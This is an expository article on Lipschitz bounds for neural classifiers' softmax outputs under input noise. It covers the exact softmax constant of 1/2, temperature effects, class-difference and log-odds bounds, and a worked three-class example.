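# Lipschitz bounds on softmax outputs: how far predicted probabilities can move when the input is noisy

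## A classifier's probabilities under input noise: terms and the basic bound

A neural classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one probability for each class on a fixed list. Noise in real inputs comes from sensors, compression, rounding and, occasionally, deliberate interference. A Lipschitz bound limits how far the probabilities can move in response to this noise. It rests on the Lipschitz condition, which requires a function's output to change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down a version of it in 1864 while studying Fourier series, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

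Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) with the first bound of this kind for a neural network, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The 2013 paper reported that changes too small to see could make an image classifier err, and its bound was a first attempt to measure how unstable a network might be.

### From input to probabilities

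Write the input as a vector x with d coordinates. All layers before the last linear one form the feature extractor f, and its output f(x) is the vector of features. The last linear layer turns features into one score per class,

z = W f(x) + b,

where W is a matrix with one row w_i for each class i and b is a vector of constants. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, so a final map, softmax, converts them into probabilities:

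p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)), with C the number of classes.

For instance, softmax turns the logits (1, 0) into probabilities of about (0.731, 0.269). The probabilities p_i are strictly positive and sum to 1. Adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the common factor cancels.

### Lengths, and how much a map stretches them

A norm assigns a length to a vector. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two other common norms are the sum of the entries' absolute values and the largest absolute value. For (3, −4), the three norms are 5, 7 and 4. From here on, ‖·‖ means the Euclidean norm.

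The Lipschitz constant of a map g is the smallest L for which

‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. The map t → 3t has constant 3. Because the inequality covers all pairs, this is a global constant, and some quite ordinary functions have none: t² gets steeper without limit. On the interval from 0 to 1, though, t² never stretches a distance by more than a factor of 2. That 2 is a local Lipschitz constant, the same factor taken only over pairs inside a stated region. For a classifier the natural region is a small ball around one input, which is also the choice in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), where the ball limits the largest change in any coordinate. (Usage varies. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, reserves "local" for the behaviour at a single point.)

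Comparing all pairs is rarely practical, but derivatives offer an alternative. The Jacobian of a map is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. For the map (x_1, x_2) → (x_1², 3x_2), its rows are (2x_1, 0) and (0, 3). For a small displacement from a point, multiplying by the Jacobian there gives approximately the change in output. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches Euclidean length, and it equals the largest singular value. For the diagonal matrix diag(3, 0.5), it is 3. A linear layer u → Wu + b has Jacobian W everywhere, and b cancels when two outputs are subtracted, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖.

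For a general differentiable map, the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over a region gives the Lipschitz constant there, provided the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as a ball does. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes the convexity condition, without which the result can fail. For example, a function that equals 0 on one interval and 1 on another interval a short distance away has zero derivative wherever it is defined, but its Lipschitz constant is not zero because its values differ between the intervals.

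Many networks also have kinks, usually because they use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU has no derivative at zero. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, handle this with a generalised Jacobian, which contains the limits of Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. The largest norm over this wider set is again the Lipschitz constant. They also warn that automatic differentiation can be wrong at a kink. For example, 2t − ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) equals t, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the software library PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at t = 0. They prove that for almost all choices of weights, however, the chain rule yields only valid elements of the generalised Jacobian.

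### Ways to measure a change in probabilities

Suppose noise moves a probability vector from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The size of this change depends on how it is measured. For a user who cares only about the first class, it is 0.2. The Euclidean distance is about 0.245. The sum of absolute differences is 0.4, and half of that sum, 0.2, is the total variation distance.

Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability vectors, is the easiest distance between whole vectors to interpret. Because both vectors sum to 1, the total increase equals the total decrease, so total variation is the amount of probability that moves between classes. It is therefore also the largest change in the probability of any set of classes. Euclidean distance has no such interpretation, but it is convenient for matrix algebra, and it bounds the change in any single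 probability.

A Lipschitz constant depends on how the change in output is measured. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the last linear layer and softmax as one map and derives two constants for it, one using the Euclidean norm of the output change and one using the sum of absolute differences. Quoting a constant without its norms can lead to an error by a factor that grows with the number of classes.

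### Two noise models and two questions

Bounded noise is any vector δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. It may be random, or it may be the most damaging vector within that bound. Gaussian noise adds an independent normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each of the d coordinates. No finite ε bounds every Gaussian noise vector, because these vectors can be arbitrarily long, though very long ones are improbable. A statement about Gaussian noise must therefore concern an average or hold with a stated probability.

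Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, study both Gaussian noise and bounded noise drawn uniformly from a ball. They ask how far one must scale up the noise before the predicted class changes with a chosen probability, and compare that scale with the length of the smallest perturbation of any kind that changes the class. Random noise can need to be much larger than that smallest perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 to handwritten digits, which people could then hardly read, and a classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations computed against particular networks, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

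Under either noise model, one can ask how far the probabilities can move or whether the top class can change. A class whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 is still the top class, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class problem changes the decision. Most of the literature on certified robustness is about whether the top class can change. Brau and colleagues call a classifier ε-robust at x if every input within distance ε of x receives the same class as x. They point out that this establishes stability but not correctness, because a confidently wrong prediction can also be robust. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) instead bounds how much a class's expected score under Gaussian noise can change when the input itself shifts by up to a fixed distance.

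### The composition rule and the basic bound

Everything so far comes together through one rule. If f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then g applied after f has a constant of at most L_g × L_f. The proof uses the definition twice, first for g and then for f:

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(u) − f(v)‖
≤ L_g L_f ‖u − v‖.

The rule gives only an upper limit, because f may not be able to produce the pair of points that g stretches most.

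Now send noise of size at most ε through the classifier. The features move by at most L_f ε. The logits then move by at most ‖W‖ L_f ε. Let S be the Lipschitz constant of softmax itself, from logits to probabilities in the Euclidean norm. With p the probabilities at x and p′ those at x + δ,

‖p′ − p‖ ≤ S × ‖W‖ × L_f × ε.

This is the basic bound. *Learning Time in Static Classifiers* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes out its last two links for video, where the "noise" is the small difference between the features of successive frames, and concludes that the predicted scores cannot jump from one frame to the next. The paper takes S to be at most 1, as much earlier work did, although Nair proved that the exact value is 1/2. The derivation makes no assumption about how the network was trained or which δ within the ball occurs, but it does need a value for L_f. For a multilayer network,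 the easy choice is the product bound, which applies the composition rule again and multiplies the constants of the layers inside f.

### A worked example

A network with two inputs, two features and three classes is small enough to check by hand. Let

f(x) = A2 ReLU(A1 x), with A1 = diag(3, 0.5) and A2 = diag(0.5, 2),

let the rows of W be (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), and let b = 0. The input is x = (1, 0.2) and the noise has Euclidean norm at most ε = 0.1. Multiplying by A1 gives (3, 0.1), ReLU leaves that alone, and A2 turns it into the features (1.5, 0.2). The logits are (3, 0.4, −1.7) and the probabilities about (0.923, 0.069, 0.008).

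For the basic bound, the spectral norm of W is √6, about 2.45: the matrix WᵀW has rows (5, 1) and (1, 5), and its larger eigenvalue is 6. The layers of f have constants 3, 1 (for ReLU) and 2, so the product bound is 6. With S = 1 the bound on the Euclidean change is

1 × 2.45 × 6 × 0.1 ≈ 1.47.

This bound is true but useless, because it excludes nothing. Two probability vectors can never be more than √2 (about 1.41) apart, which is the distance between certainty in one class and certainty in another.

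The real change is easy to find here. Every input in the ball has two positive coordinates, so ReLU never acts and the logits are simply (3x_1, 2x_2, −1.5x_1 − x_2). Dividing the softmax formula through by exp(z_1) gives

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(z_2 − z_1) + exp(z_3 − z_1)),

and the noise that lowers this most is about (−0.088, 0.047), on the edge of the ball. It brings the probabilities to about (0.893, 0.095, 0.012), so p_1 drops by about 0.030. The table gives the largest change under each measure, over all noise of this size.

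| Measure of change | Largest real change at ε = 0.1 | Largest possible between any two probability vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 | 0.030 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.040 | 1.41 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.059 | 2 |
| Total variation distance | 0.030 | 1 |

The basic bound is thus about 37 times the Euclidean change. Reducing the noise doesn't lower this ratio, because the bound shrinks in proportion to ε and the actual change shrinks roughly in proportion too. For very small ε, the ratio is a little over 40. Part of the excess comes from the 6, which combines the largest stretch of A1 with the largest stretch of A2 even though they act on different coordinates. Much of the rest arises because a change in the logits moves the softmax output far less at a confident prediction than where softmax is most sensitive.

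Oddly enough, the same crude constants do settle the other question. Class 1 leads class 2 by 2.6 in the logits. If the logit vector moves by a distance r, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2 × r, and here r is at most 2.45 × 6 × ε. The lead therefore survives as long as ε is below 2.6 / (√2 × 14.7), about 0.125. This is the Euclidean case of a certificate that Brau and colleagues place at the centre of their tutorial. So at ε = 0.1 the top class provably cannot change, even though the basic bound would let its probability fall to nothing. (The nearest input at which two classes really tie is 0.72 away.)

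### What makes a number a guarantee

A small upper bound rules out damaging perturbations, but a large one is not evidence that a network is fragile, as Szegedy and colleagues noted about their own bounds. The opposite mistake, treating a measurement at one point as a bound, is more dangerous.

In the example, the gradient of p_1 at x has length 0.254. Multiplying this by the noise size predicts a drop of at most 0.0254, but the real drop is 0.0296. The prediction is too low because the noise moves the input to places where p_1 falls more steeply than it does at x. Over the whole ball, the gradient's length reaches about 0.341, which gives a valid limit of 0.034, close to the real drop.

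Sampling more points doesn't fix the problem in general. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, examined CLEVER, a robustness score that estimates a local Lipschitz constant from gradients at randomly sampled inputs. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, sensitive network, rounding each input value to one of, say, 255 levels per unit. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the function looks constant at the sampled points, yet the network behind the staircase is as sensitive as before. A true staircase has jumps and therefore no Lipschitz constant, which would put it outside the method's stated scope, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. The constant is now finite but huge, and the chance that any sample lands on a ramp can be made arbitrarily small. The sampled estimate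 can therefore fall far below the true constant, so it isn't a guaranteed bound.

He adds that a digital computer rounds every number, so the function it evaluates changes in tiny jumps and, unless it is constant, is not strictly Lipschitz. This applies to proofs as well as to estimates. The basic bound holds for the network as a function of real numbers, so a guarantee for the running program needs an allowance for rounding.

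## How strongly softmax passes on a change in its logits

Three of the four factors in the basic bound depend on the network or the noise, but the fourth, S, depends only on softmax and is the same for every classifier. The worked example used S = 1 and gave a bound that ruled out no possible change in the probabilities. The exact value of S is 1/2. The proof takes only a few lines, and the matrix in it also shows when softmax passes on much less than half of a change in the logits.

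### The Jacobian as a variance

The easiest route to the derivatives goes through the logarithm,

log p_i = z_i − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)).

Its derivative with respect to z_j is 1 − p_i if j = i, and −p_j otherwise. Multiplying by p_i turns the derivative of log p_i into the derivative of p_i itself:

∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i (1 − p_i), and ∂p_i/∂z_j = −p_i p_j for j ≠ i.

As a matrix, this is

J = Diag(p) − p pᵀ,

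where Diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and p pᵀ has the product p_i p_j in row i and column j. In the worked example, where p is about (0.923, 0.069, 0.008), the rows of J are

(0.0710, −0.0633, −0.0077),
(−0.0633, 0.0639, −0.0006),
(−0.0077, −0.0006, 0.0083).

A rise of 0.1 in the first logit therefore adds about 0.007 to p_1, and nearly all of that comes from class 2.

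Let v be any small change in the logits. Entry i of Jv is p_i (v_i − m), where m = p_1 v_1 + … + p_C v_C is the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. So a class gains probability when its logit rises by more than this average and loses probability when it rises by less. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, point out that the same matrix appears in the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads when its payoff is above average.

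Multiplying by v once more gives a single number,

vᵀ J v = Σ p_i v_i² − (Σ p_i v_i)².

The right-hand side is a mean of squares minus a squared mean, which is the variance of the entries of v when entry i has probability p_i. A variance is never negative, so the symmetric matrix J has no negative eigenvalues. Its spectral norm, which measures how strongly softmax can react at a given p, is therefore the largest value of this variance, vᵀ J v, over all v of Euclidean length 1.

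If every entry of v is the same number, the average m equals each v_i, so Jv is zero. This is the derivative form of the earlier observation that adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Any part of the noise that shifts all the logits equally therefore has no effect on the probabilities, however large it is.

### Why the constant is 1/2

For the Euclidean norm, the variance gives the answer almost at once, and Luo and colleagues prove it this way. Popoviciu's inequality states that a quantity confined to an interval of length r has variance at most r²/4. The extreme case puts half the probability at each end. Any two entries a and b of a unit vector satisfy

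(a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2,

so the entries of v lie in an interval of length at most √2. Their variance is then at most 2/4 = 1/2.

Nair proves more, namely that 1/2 is the constant in every ℓ_q norm. (He writes p for the order of the norm; q avoids a clash with the probabilities.) The ℓ_q norm of v is the q-th root of the sum of |v_i|^q. For q = 1 it is the sum of absolute values, for q = 2 it is the Euclidean norm, and as q grows without limit it becomes the largest absolute value, the case q = ∞. His theorem is that for every q from 1 to ∞

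‖p′ − p‖_q ≤ 1/2 × ‖z′ − z‖_q,

with the same norm on both sides.

The proof begins with q = ∞. Suppose that no entry of v exceeds 1 in absolute value. Then entry i of Jv is at most the sum of the absolute values in row i of J, and the right choice of signs in v reaches that sum. The row sum is

p_i (1 − p_i) + Σ_{j≠i} p_i p_j = 2 p_i (1 − p_i),

because the other probabilities add up to 1 − p_i. The product p_i (1 − p_i) is never more than 1/4, which it reaches at p_i = 1/2, so no row sum exceeds 1/2. For q = 1, the stretch factor of a matrix is its largest column sum instead. But J is symmetric, so its column sums are its row sums and the same limit applies.

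For the norms between these two, Nair uses an interpolation inequality. Write ‖A‖_q for the largest factor by which a matrix A stretches lengths in the ℓ_q norm. Then

‖A‖_q ≤ ‖A‖_1^(1/q) × ‖A‖_∞^(1 − 1/q).

To see why, take q between 1 and ∞. The triangle inequality together with Hölder's inequality, which bounds a sum of products by a product of norms, gives for each i

|(Av)_i|^q ≤ (Σ_j |A_ij|)^(q−1) × Σ_j |A_ij| |v_j|^q.

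The first factor is a row sum to the power q − 1, so it is at most ‖A‖_∞^(q−1). Summing over i multiplies each |v_j|^q by the sum of column j, which is at most ‖A‖_1. Taking the q-th root gives the inequality. For the softmax Jacobian, both norms on the right are at most 1/2 and their exponents sum to 1, so the product is at most 1/2. Since the set of all logit vectors is convex, this bound on the Jacobian's norm also bounds the Lipschitz constant.

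Because the same constant holds for all these norms, there is no need to convert between them. Gao and Pavel needed a bound on the largest absolute change for a result on learning in games. They derived it from a Euclidean constant, and changing the norm multiplied that constant by √n for n options. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the same conversion would increase a Euclidean constant of 1 to about 31.6. Under the direct bound, if no logit moves by more than 0.1, no probability moves by more than 0.05, however many classes there are.

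### How close softmax comes to 1/2

For q = 1 and q = ∞, the Jacobian norm equals 1/2 whenever a class has probability 1/2. For example, with ten classes, the logits (ln 9, 0, …, 0) give the first class probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/18.

For q strictly between 1 and ∞, the condition is stricter, and the Jacobian norm equals 1/2 only if two classes have probability 1/2 each and the rest have zero. When there are only two classes, equal logits meet this condition. With more than two, the norm can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 but never reaches it, because softmax gives every class a positive probability. No smaller constant holds for all logits, so the Lipschitz constant is still 1/2.

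Nair gives an example with ten classes: two logits equal to 0 and the other eight equal to −20. The sensitive direction raises one of the two leading logits and lowers the other by the same amount. For a step of length 0.0001 in that direction, the ratio of output change to input change works out at about 0.499999995. (The paper prints 0.49999995, apparently with a nine missing.)

Softmax is therefore about as sensitive to its logits as it can be when two classes are almost equally likely and all the others have almost no probability. An example is an image classifier that assigns a probability of about one half each to "wolf" and "husky".

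### Where 1 and 1/4 come from

The value 1 usually comes from a proposition in Gao and Pavel's paper. They start from the same variance formula and drop the squared mean, which can only make the expression larger. The remaining term, Σ p_i v_i², is at most 1 for a unit vector v. This upper bound is correct but loose. Σ p_i v_i² gets close to 1 only when one class holds nearly all the probability and v points along that class's logit. The squared mean is then also close to 1, so the two terms nearly cancel and softmax hardly reacts. Dropping the squared mean makes this case look like the worst one. Nair lists nine papers from 2017 to 2024 that use the value 1 and remarks that some of them treat it as obvious.

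Three derivations of the constant 1/2 appeared in quick succession. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, obtained it as an upper bound in the Euclidean norm. Nair then proved the bound for all ℓ_q norms in October 2025, in a paper that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. He objects that Yudin and colleagues used only a probability vector with exact zeros to show that the bound can't be lowered, and softmax never produces such a vector. He is right, but the constant is still 1/2, since nearby vectors without zeros come arbitrarily close to attaining it. The third derivation is the variance proof in the review by Luo and colleagues.

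Nair also reports a claim of 1/4, which he attributes to Xu and colleagues in *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023). If 1/4 were right for the whole vector, every bound based on 1/2 could be halved, but the ten-class example rules this out. However, 1/4 is the right answer to a related question, which is easy to identify in the two-class case.

With two classes, p_1 depends only on the difference t = z_1 − z_2, through the logistic function s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), also known as the sigmoid. Its slope is s(t)(1 − s(t)), which is at most 1/4. So one probability, as a function of one logit difference, does have the constant 1/4. (Here too the literature had an inflated value: Luo and colleagues note that Scaman and Virmaux gave 1 for the sigmoid.) Now measure both sides in the Euclidean norm instead. A change of length r in the pair of logits can change t by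 as much as √2 r, when the two logits move in opposite directions. That moves p_1 by up to √2 r/4. And p_2 moves by the same amount the other way, so the length of the change in the pair is √2 times larger again:

√2 × √2 × r/4 = r/2.

The abstract of Xu and colleagues' paper describes a bound based on a weighted sum of the Lipschitz constants of the individual softmax elements. A value of 1/4 would fit this approach, since no entry of J exceeds 1/4 in absolute value.

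Other pairs of norms give different constants, all derived from the same matrix. These constants hold for any number of classes, and none can be lowered.

| Change in the logits | Change in the probabilities | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | One probability | 1/4 |
| Euclidean | One probability, or total variation | √2/4 ≈ 0.354 |
| Euclidean | Euclidean | 1/2 |
| Largest absolute value | Largest absolute value | 1/2 |
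| Largest absolute value | Sum of absolute values | 1 |

In the worked example, the noise can move the logits by at most 1.47 according to the layer constants. Using S = 1/2 lowers the bound on the Euclidean change in the probabilities from 1.47 to 0.73. This is the first bound to rule out any change, because two probability vectors can never be more than √2 (about 1.41) apart. For class 1 alone, the second line of the table limits the drop in p_1 to 0.354 × 1.47, or about 0.52, so p_1 provably stays above 0.40. Its actual value stays above 0.89. The Euclidean bound is still about 18 times the true change.

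### Measurements on trained models

Nair also measured how strongly softmax passes on changes inside trained models. He took vectors that a model feeds into softmax, added a small random vector of fixed length to each, and divided the length of the output change by the length of the input change. He repeated this for several norms and several lengths of the added vector, and took the largest ratio in each setting.

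For ResNet-50, an image classifier, he took the class logits for 25,000 images, first from CIFAR-100 and then from ImageNet. The ratios stayed well below 1/2. He did the same with attention scores, which a transformer also passes through softmax to weight the parts of its input. In three sizes of vision transformer, with 86 to 632 million parameters and 100 images from each collection, the largest ratio over all layers, attention heads and positions stayed below 1/2. The language models GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B came much closer to 1/2, with largest ratios of 0.4999 and 0.4995 respectively on 100 prompts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations.

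These experiments can't confirm the upper limit, which rests on the proof, but the language model results show that logits near the worst case occur in practice. The low ResNet ratios are weaker evidence of low sensitivity than they look. When two of 1,000 classes tie and the rest are negligible, softmax multiplies changes in one direction by almost 1/2 and nearly eliminates changes in all the others. A random vector has only about 3% of its Euclidean length along that one direction, so the typical Euclidean ratio would be around 0.016 even at the most sensitive logits. In language models of this type, each word attends only to itself and to earlier words, so the second position in a prompt has two scores. A random change to two scores is often close to the most sensitive direction, which may be why these models' ratios came so close to 1/2, though Nair doesn't discuss it.

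In the ResNet test, the noise was added to the logits rather than the images, so the test shows how softmax behaves on realistic logits but not how far noise in an image would have moved them.

### Sensitivity at a single point

Softmax passes on much less of a change in its logits away from a two-way tie. If one class has probability 0.99, its row sum is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, and no other row sum is larger. By the interpolation inequality, the stretch factor at that point is at most 0.0198 in every ℓ_q norm, about 1/25 of the global constant.

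The row sum can be improved on in the Euclidean norm. Write p_(1) and p_(2) for the largest and second-largest probabilities. Yudin and colleagues prove that the spectral norm of J lies between p_(2) and

p_(1) × (1 − p_(1) + p_(2)),

which is never larger than the row-sum limit 2 p_(1) (1 − p_(1)). The two limits coincide when there are only two classes. When the remaining probability is spread over many classes, p_(2) is small and the new limit can be close to half the old one. They compared the limits on the attention weights of a large vision transformer processing ImageNet images. The new one had a mean relative error of 0.035 and the row sum one of 0.85. A cruder limit from a standard eigenvalue theorem, simply p_(1), had a mean relative error of about 20. In the worked example the exact norm at x is 0.131, the limit of Yudin and colleagues gives 0.134 and the row sum gives 0.142.

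Their formula also shows that low sensitivity doesn't imply confidence. Softmax responds weakly to changes in its logits when one class has nearly all the probability, but also when every class has only a little. With 1,000 equally likely classes, for example, the norm is exactly 0.001.

The local sensitivity of softmax can't replace 1/2 in the basic bound, because sensitivity can increase as the logits move. Take two classes with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. Shifting their logits towards each other by about 2.3 each, a Euclidean distance of 3.25, makes the probabilities equal. Multiplying that distance by the local sensitivity at the starting point, 0.0198, gives an estimated change of 0.064 in the probability vector. The actual change is 0.69, nearly eleven times as much, because sensitivity rises along the whole path and reaches 1/2 at the end.

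A valid local constant has to cover every logit vector that the noise could produce, so it is affected by the looseness of the other factors. In the worked example, the layer constants allow the logits to move anywhere within a distance of 1.47. At one edge of that ball, the probabilities are about (0.62, 0.37, 0.02) and the spectral norm of J is 0.46, so a local constant for the whole ball could improve on 1/2 by at most 8%. The logits that noise of this size actually produces keep p_1 above 0.89, where the row sum is never more than about 0.19. Achieving most of the possible gain therefore requires a tighter estimate of where the logits can go.

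### Temperature

Many classifiers divide their logits by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_C / T)).

Raising the temperature T moves every class's probability towards 1/C, while lowering it concentrates the probability on the class with the largest logit. Gao and Pavel use the inverse temperature, λ = 1/T, and show that it multiplies the Jacobian. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1/(2T) in every ℓ_q norm. Nair checked this scaling on randomly initialised reinforcement-learning agents that choose actions through softmax. In a task with two actions and λ = 4, where the constant is 2, he measured 1.9996.

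Temperature changes how far the probabilities move, but not the predicted class or how much noise the prediction can provably withstand. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature T keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class stays the same. The top class's lead and the distance that noise can move the logits are both divided by T, so the certified radius in the worked example remains 0.125.

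Even there, a smaller bound needn't mean steadier probabilities. For the worked example, with noise of size 0.1:

| T | p_1 at x | Bound on the Euclidean change | Largest real Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.73 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.37 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.073 | 0.011 |

Raising T from 1 to 2 halves the bound, yet the probabilities actually change more. Dividing the logits by 2 halves any change in them, but it also moves the prediction from a confident region, where softmax is barely sensitive to its input, to a more even one, where it is more than twice as sensitive. At T = 10 the smaller logit changes outweigh the higher sensitivity, and the probabilities hardly move. They are also much less informative, since class 1 has dropped from 92% to 42% without any change in the network's ranking of the classes.

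## Tighter bounds from class differences and log-odds

With S = 1/2, the bound in the worked example is still 0.73, although the Euclidean change never exceeds 0.040. The bound is loose partly because it depends on the length of the logit change. A shift common to all the logits adds to that length but doesn't affect the probabilities. Measuring only the differences between logits excludes this shift and also leads to a bound on log-odds that takes the starting probabilities into account.

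### Only the range of the logit change matters

Let v be a change in the logits and let r be its range, the largest entry minus the smallest. The change (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.67 but range only 0.3. With J the softmax Jacobian at any probability vector p, three limits hold:

- the absolute values of the entries of Jv sum to at most r/2;
- the Euclidean norm of Jv is at most r/(2√2);
- no entry of Jv exceeds r/4 in absolute value.

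One short argument proves all three. Entry i of Jv is p_i (v_i − m), where m is the average of v weighted by p. These entries sum to zero, so the positive ones add up to some total G and the negative ones to −G. Let P be the combined probability of the classes with v_i > m. Their excess over m is at most max v − m, and the shortfall of the others is at most m − min v, so

G ≤ P (max v − m) and G ≤ (1 − P)(m − min v).

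Divide the left inequality by P and the right one by 1 − P, then add them. The result is G/(P(1 − P)) ≤ r, which means

G ≤ P(1 − P) r ≤ r/4.

(If all entries of v are equal, G is zero and there is nothing to prove.) The absolute sum is 2G, so it is at most r/2. No entry can exceed G. The squares of non-negative numbers add up to at most the square of their total, so the positive entries contribute at most G² to the squared Euclidean norm, and so do the negative entries. The Euclidean norm is therefore at most √2 G, which is at most r/(2√2).

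The limits hold for changes of any size. Along the straight line from the old logits to the new ones, J varies but v stays the same, and the limits hold for every J. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so it is at most r/4.

All five constants in the earlier table of norm pairs follow from this lemma. For instance, a logit change of Euclidean length ρ has range at most √2 ρ, so the Euclidean change in the probabilities is at most √2 ρ/(2√2) = ρ/2.

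### Class-weight distances

When the features move by a vector u, the difference between logits i and j changes by (w_i − w_j)·u. The range of the logit change is therefore at most D(W) ‖u‖, where D(W) is the largest Euclidean distance between two rows of W. By the lemma, softmax(Wx + b), as a function of the features x, has a Lipschitz constant of at most D(W)/(2√2) if the output change is measured in the Euclidean norm, and at most D(W)/2 if it is measured as the sum of absolute differences.

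Chen and Xia derive both formulas in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. For the absolute sum, they combine the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with Popoviciu's. For the Euclidean norm, they compute the extreme case in which all the probability sits on the largest and smallest entries of v, then assert that probability on intermediate entries can't make the change larger. The argument with G proves that claim.

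They also state that the two constants are exact, but this requires a condition they don't mention. Their proof lets p range over all probability vectors, but a layer with few features may not be able to produce them all. For example, with one feature, three classes with weights −1, 0 and 1, and b = 0, D(W) is 2, so the formula gives 1 for the absolute sum. The real constant is about 0.70, because the middle class still has probability 1/3 when the outer two are tied. The constants are exact if the differences between one row and each of the others are linearly independent, which requires at least C − 1 features for C classes. Both constants are valid upper bounds in every case.

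For the worked example, the three distances between rows are 2.83, 3.16 and 3.16, so D(W) = √10 ≈ 3.16. With L_f at most 6 and ε = 0.1, the Euclidean bound becomes

3.16/(2√2) × 6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.67.

This is only slightly below 0.73. In general D(W) is at most √2 ‖W‖, so the new bound is never looser than the old one. It can be much tighter, because some changes to W alter the spectral norm without affecting the classifier's output.

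Adding (3, 3) to every row of the example's W gives the rows (5, 3), (3, 5) and (2, 2). At any given input, all three logits change by the same amount, so the probabilities are unchanged. D(W) is still 3.16, but the spectral norm rises from 2.45 to 8.49. The bound that uses the spectral norm rises from 0.73 to 2.55, which makes it useless because it is well above the largest possible distance between two probability vectors.

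Subtracting the average row from every row fixes this, and no other common shift gives a smaller spectral norm. In the example, it reduces the norm to 2.31 and the Euclidean bound to 0.69, still slightly above the 0.67 from D(W).

The product D(W) L_f is only an upper bound on the pairwise constant M, the largest Lipschitz constant of the difference between any two logits as a function of the input. Noise of size ε produces a logit change of range at most Mε. In the example, the layer constants give M ≤ 3.16 × 6 ≈ 19.0, so the range is at most 1.90.

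### The log-odds bound

The range lemma gives the same limit however confident the prediction is. In the example, it allows p_1 to fall by r/4 ≈ 0.47, although softmax is fairly insensitive at p_1 = 0.923. As discussed in the previous section, we can't just multiply by the sensitivity at the starting point, because sensitivity can rise as the logits move, but using log-odds avoids this problem.

The log-odds of a probability q are log(q/(1 − q)). They are 0 for q = 0.5 and about 2.2 for q = 0.9, and the logistic function s converts them back into probabilities. For a group A of classes, the softmax denominator cancels from the odds:

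p(A)/(1 − p(A)) = (sum of exp(z_j) over A) / (sum of exp(z_j) over the other classes).

Suppose that every logit changes by an amount between a and a + r. Each exponential is then multiplied by a factor between exp(a) and exp(a + r). The odds of any class, or of any group of classes, are the sum of its exponentials divided by the sum of all the others, and each sum is multiplied by a factor in that same range. The odds therefore change by a factor of at most exp(r) in either direction, so the log-odds change by at most r.

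For noise of size at most ε, r is at most Mε. If t_i denotes the log-odds of class i at x, its probability at every noisy input satisfies

s(t_i − Mε) ≤ p_i ≤ s(t_i + Mε).

In the worked example, class 1 has log-odds of 2.48. Noise can lower them by at most 1.90, so they stay above 2.48 − 1.90 ≈ 0.59 and p_1 stays above 0.64. This limits the drop in p_1 to 0.28, while the range lemma allows 0.47 and the constants of the previous section allow 0.52. The bound improves more for unlikely classes. For example, p_3 starts at 0.008, and the log-odds bound keeps it below 0.054, while the range lemma allows it to reach 0.48.

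Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any group, so the same argument bounds it too. A group with log-odds t can gain at most s(t + r) − s(t). This gain is largest when the move is symmetric about zero, from −r/2 to r/2, and there it equals tanh(r/4). Hence

total variation ≤ tanh(Mε/4).

For small noise, the bound tanh(Mε/4) is close to the linear bound Mε/4, but it never exceeds 1. Two classes reach the bound tanh(r/4) when their logit difference moves from −r/2 to r/2, which swaps their probabilities. Reaching tanh(Mε/4) also requires a noise vector of size ε that changes this difference by the full Mε.

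The hyperbolic tangent bound of 0.44 holds even at the worst starting point, and the example's x allows a tighter one. When the log-odds of the top class exceed r/2, no other group's probability can change by more than the drop allowed for that class, because every other group's possible move lies further from the symmetric one. Total variation is therefore also at most 0.28. The Euclidean change is at most √2 times the total variation, by the argument that bounded the norm by √2 G, so it is at most 0.40.

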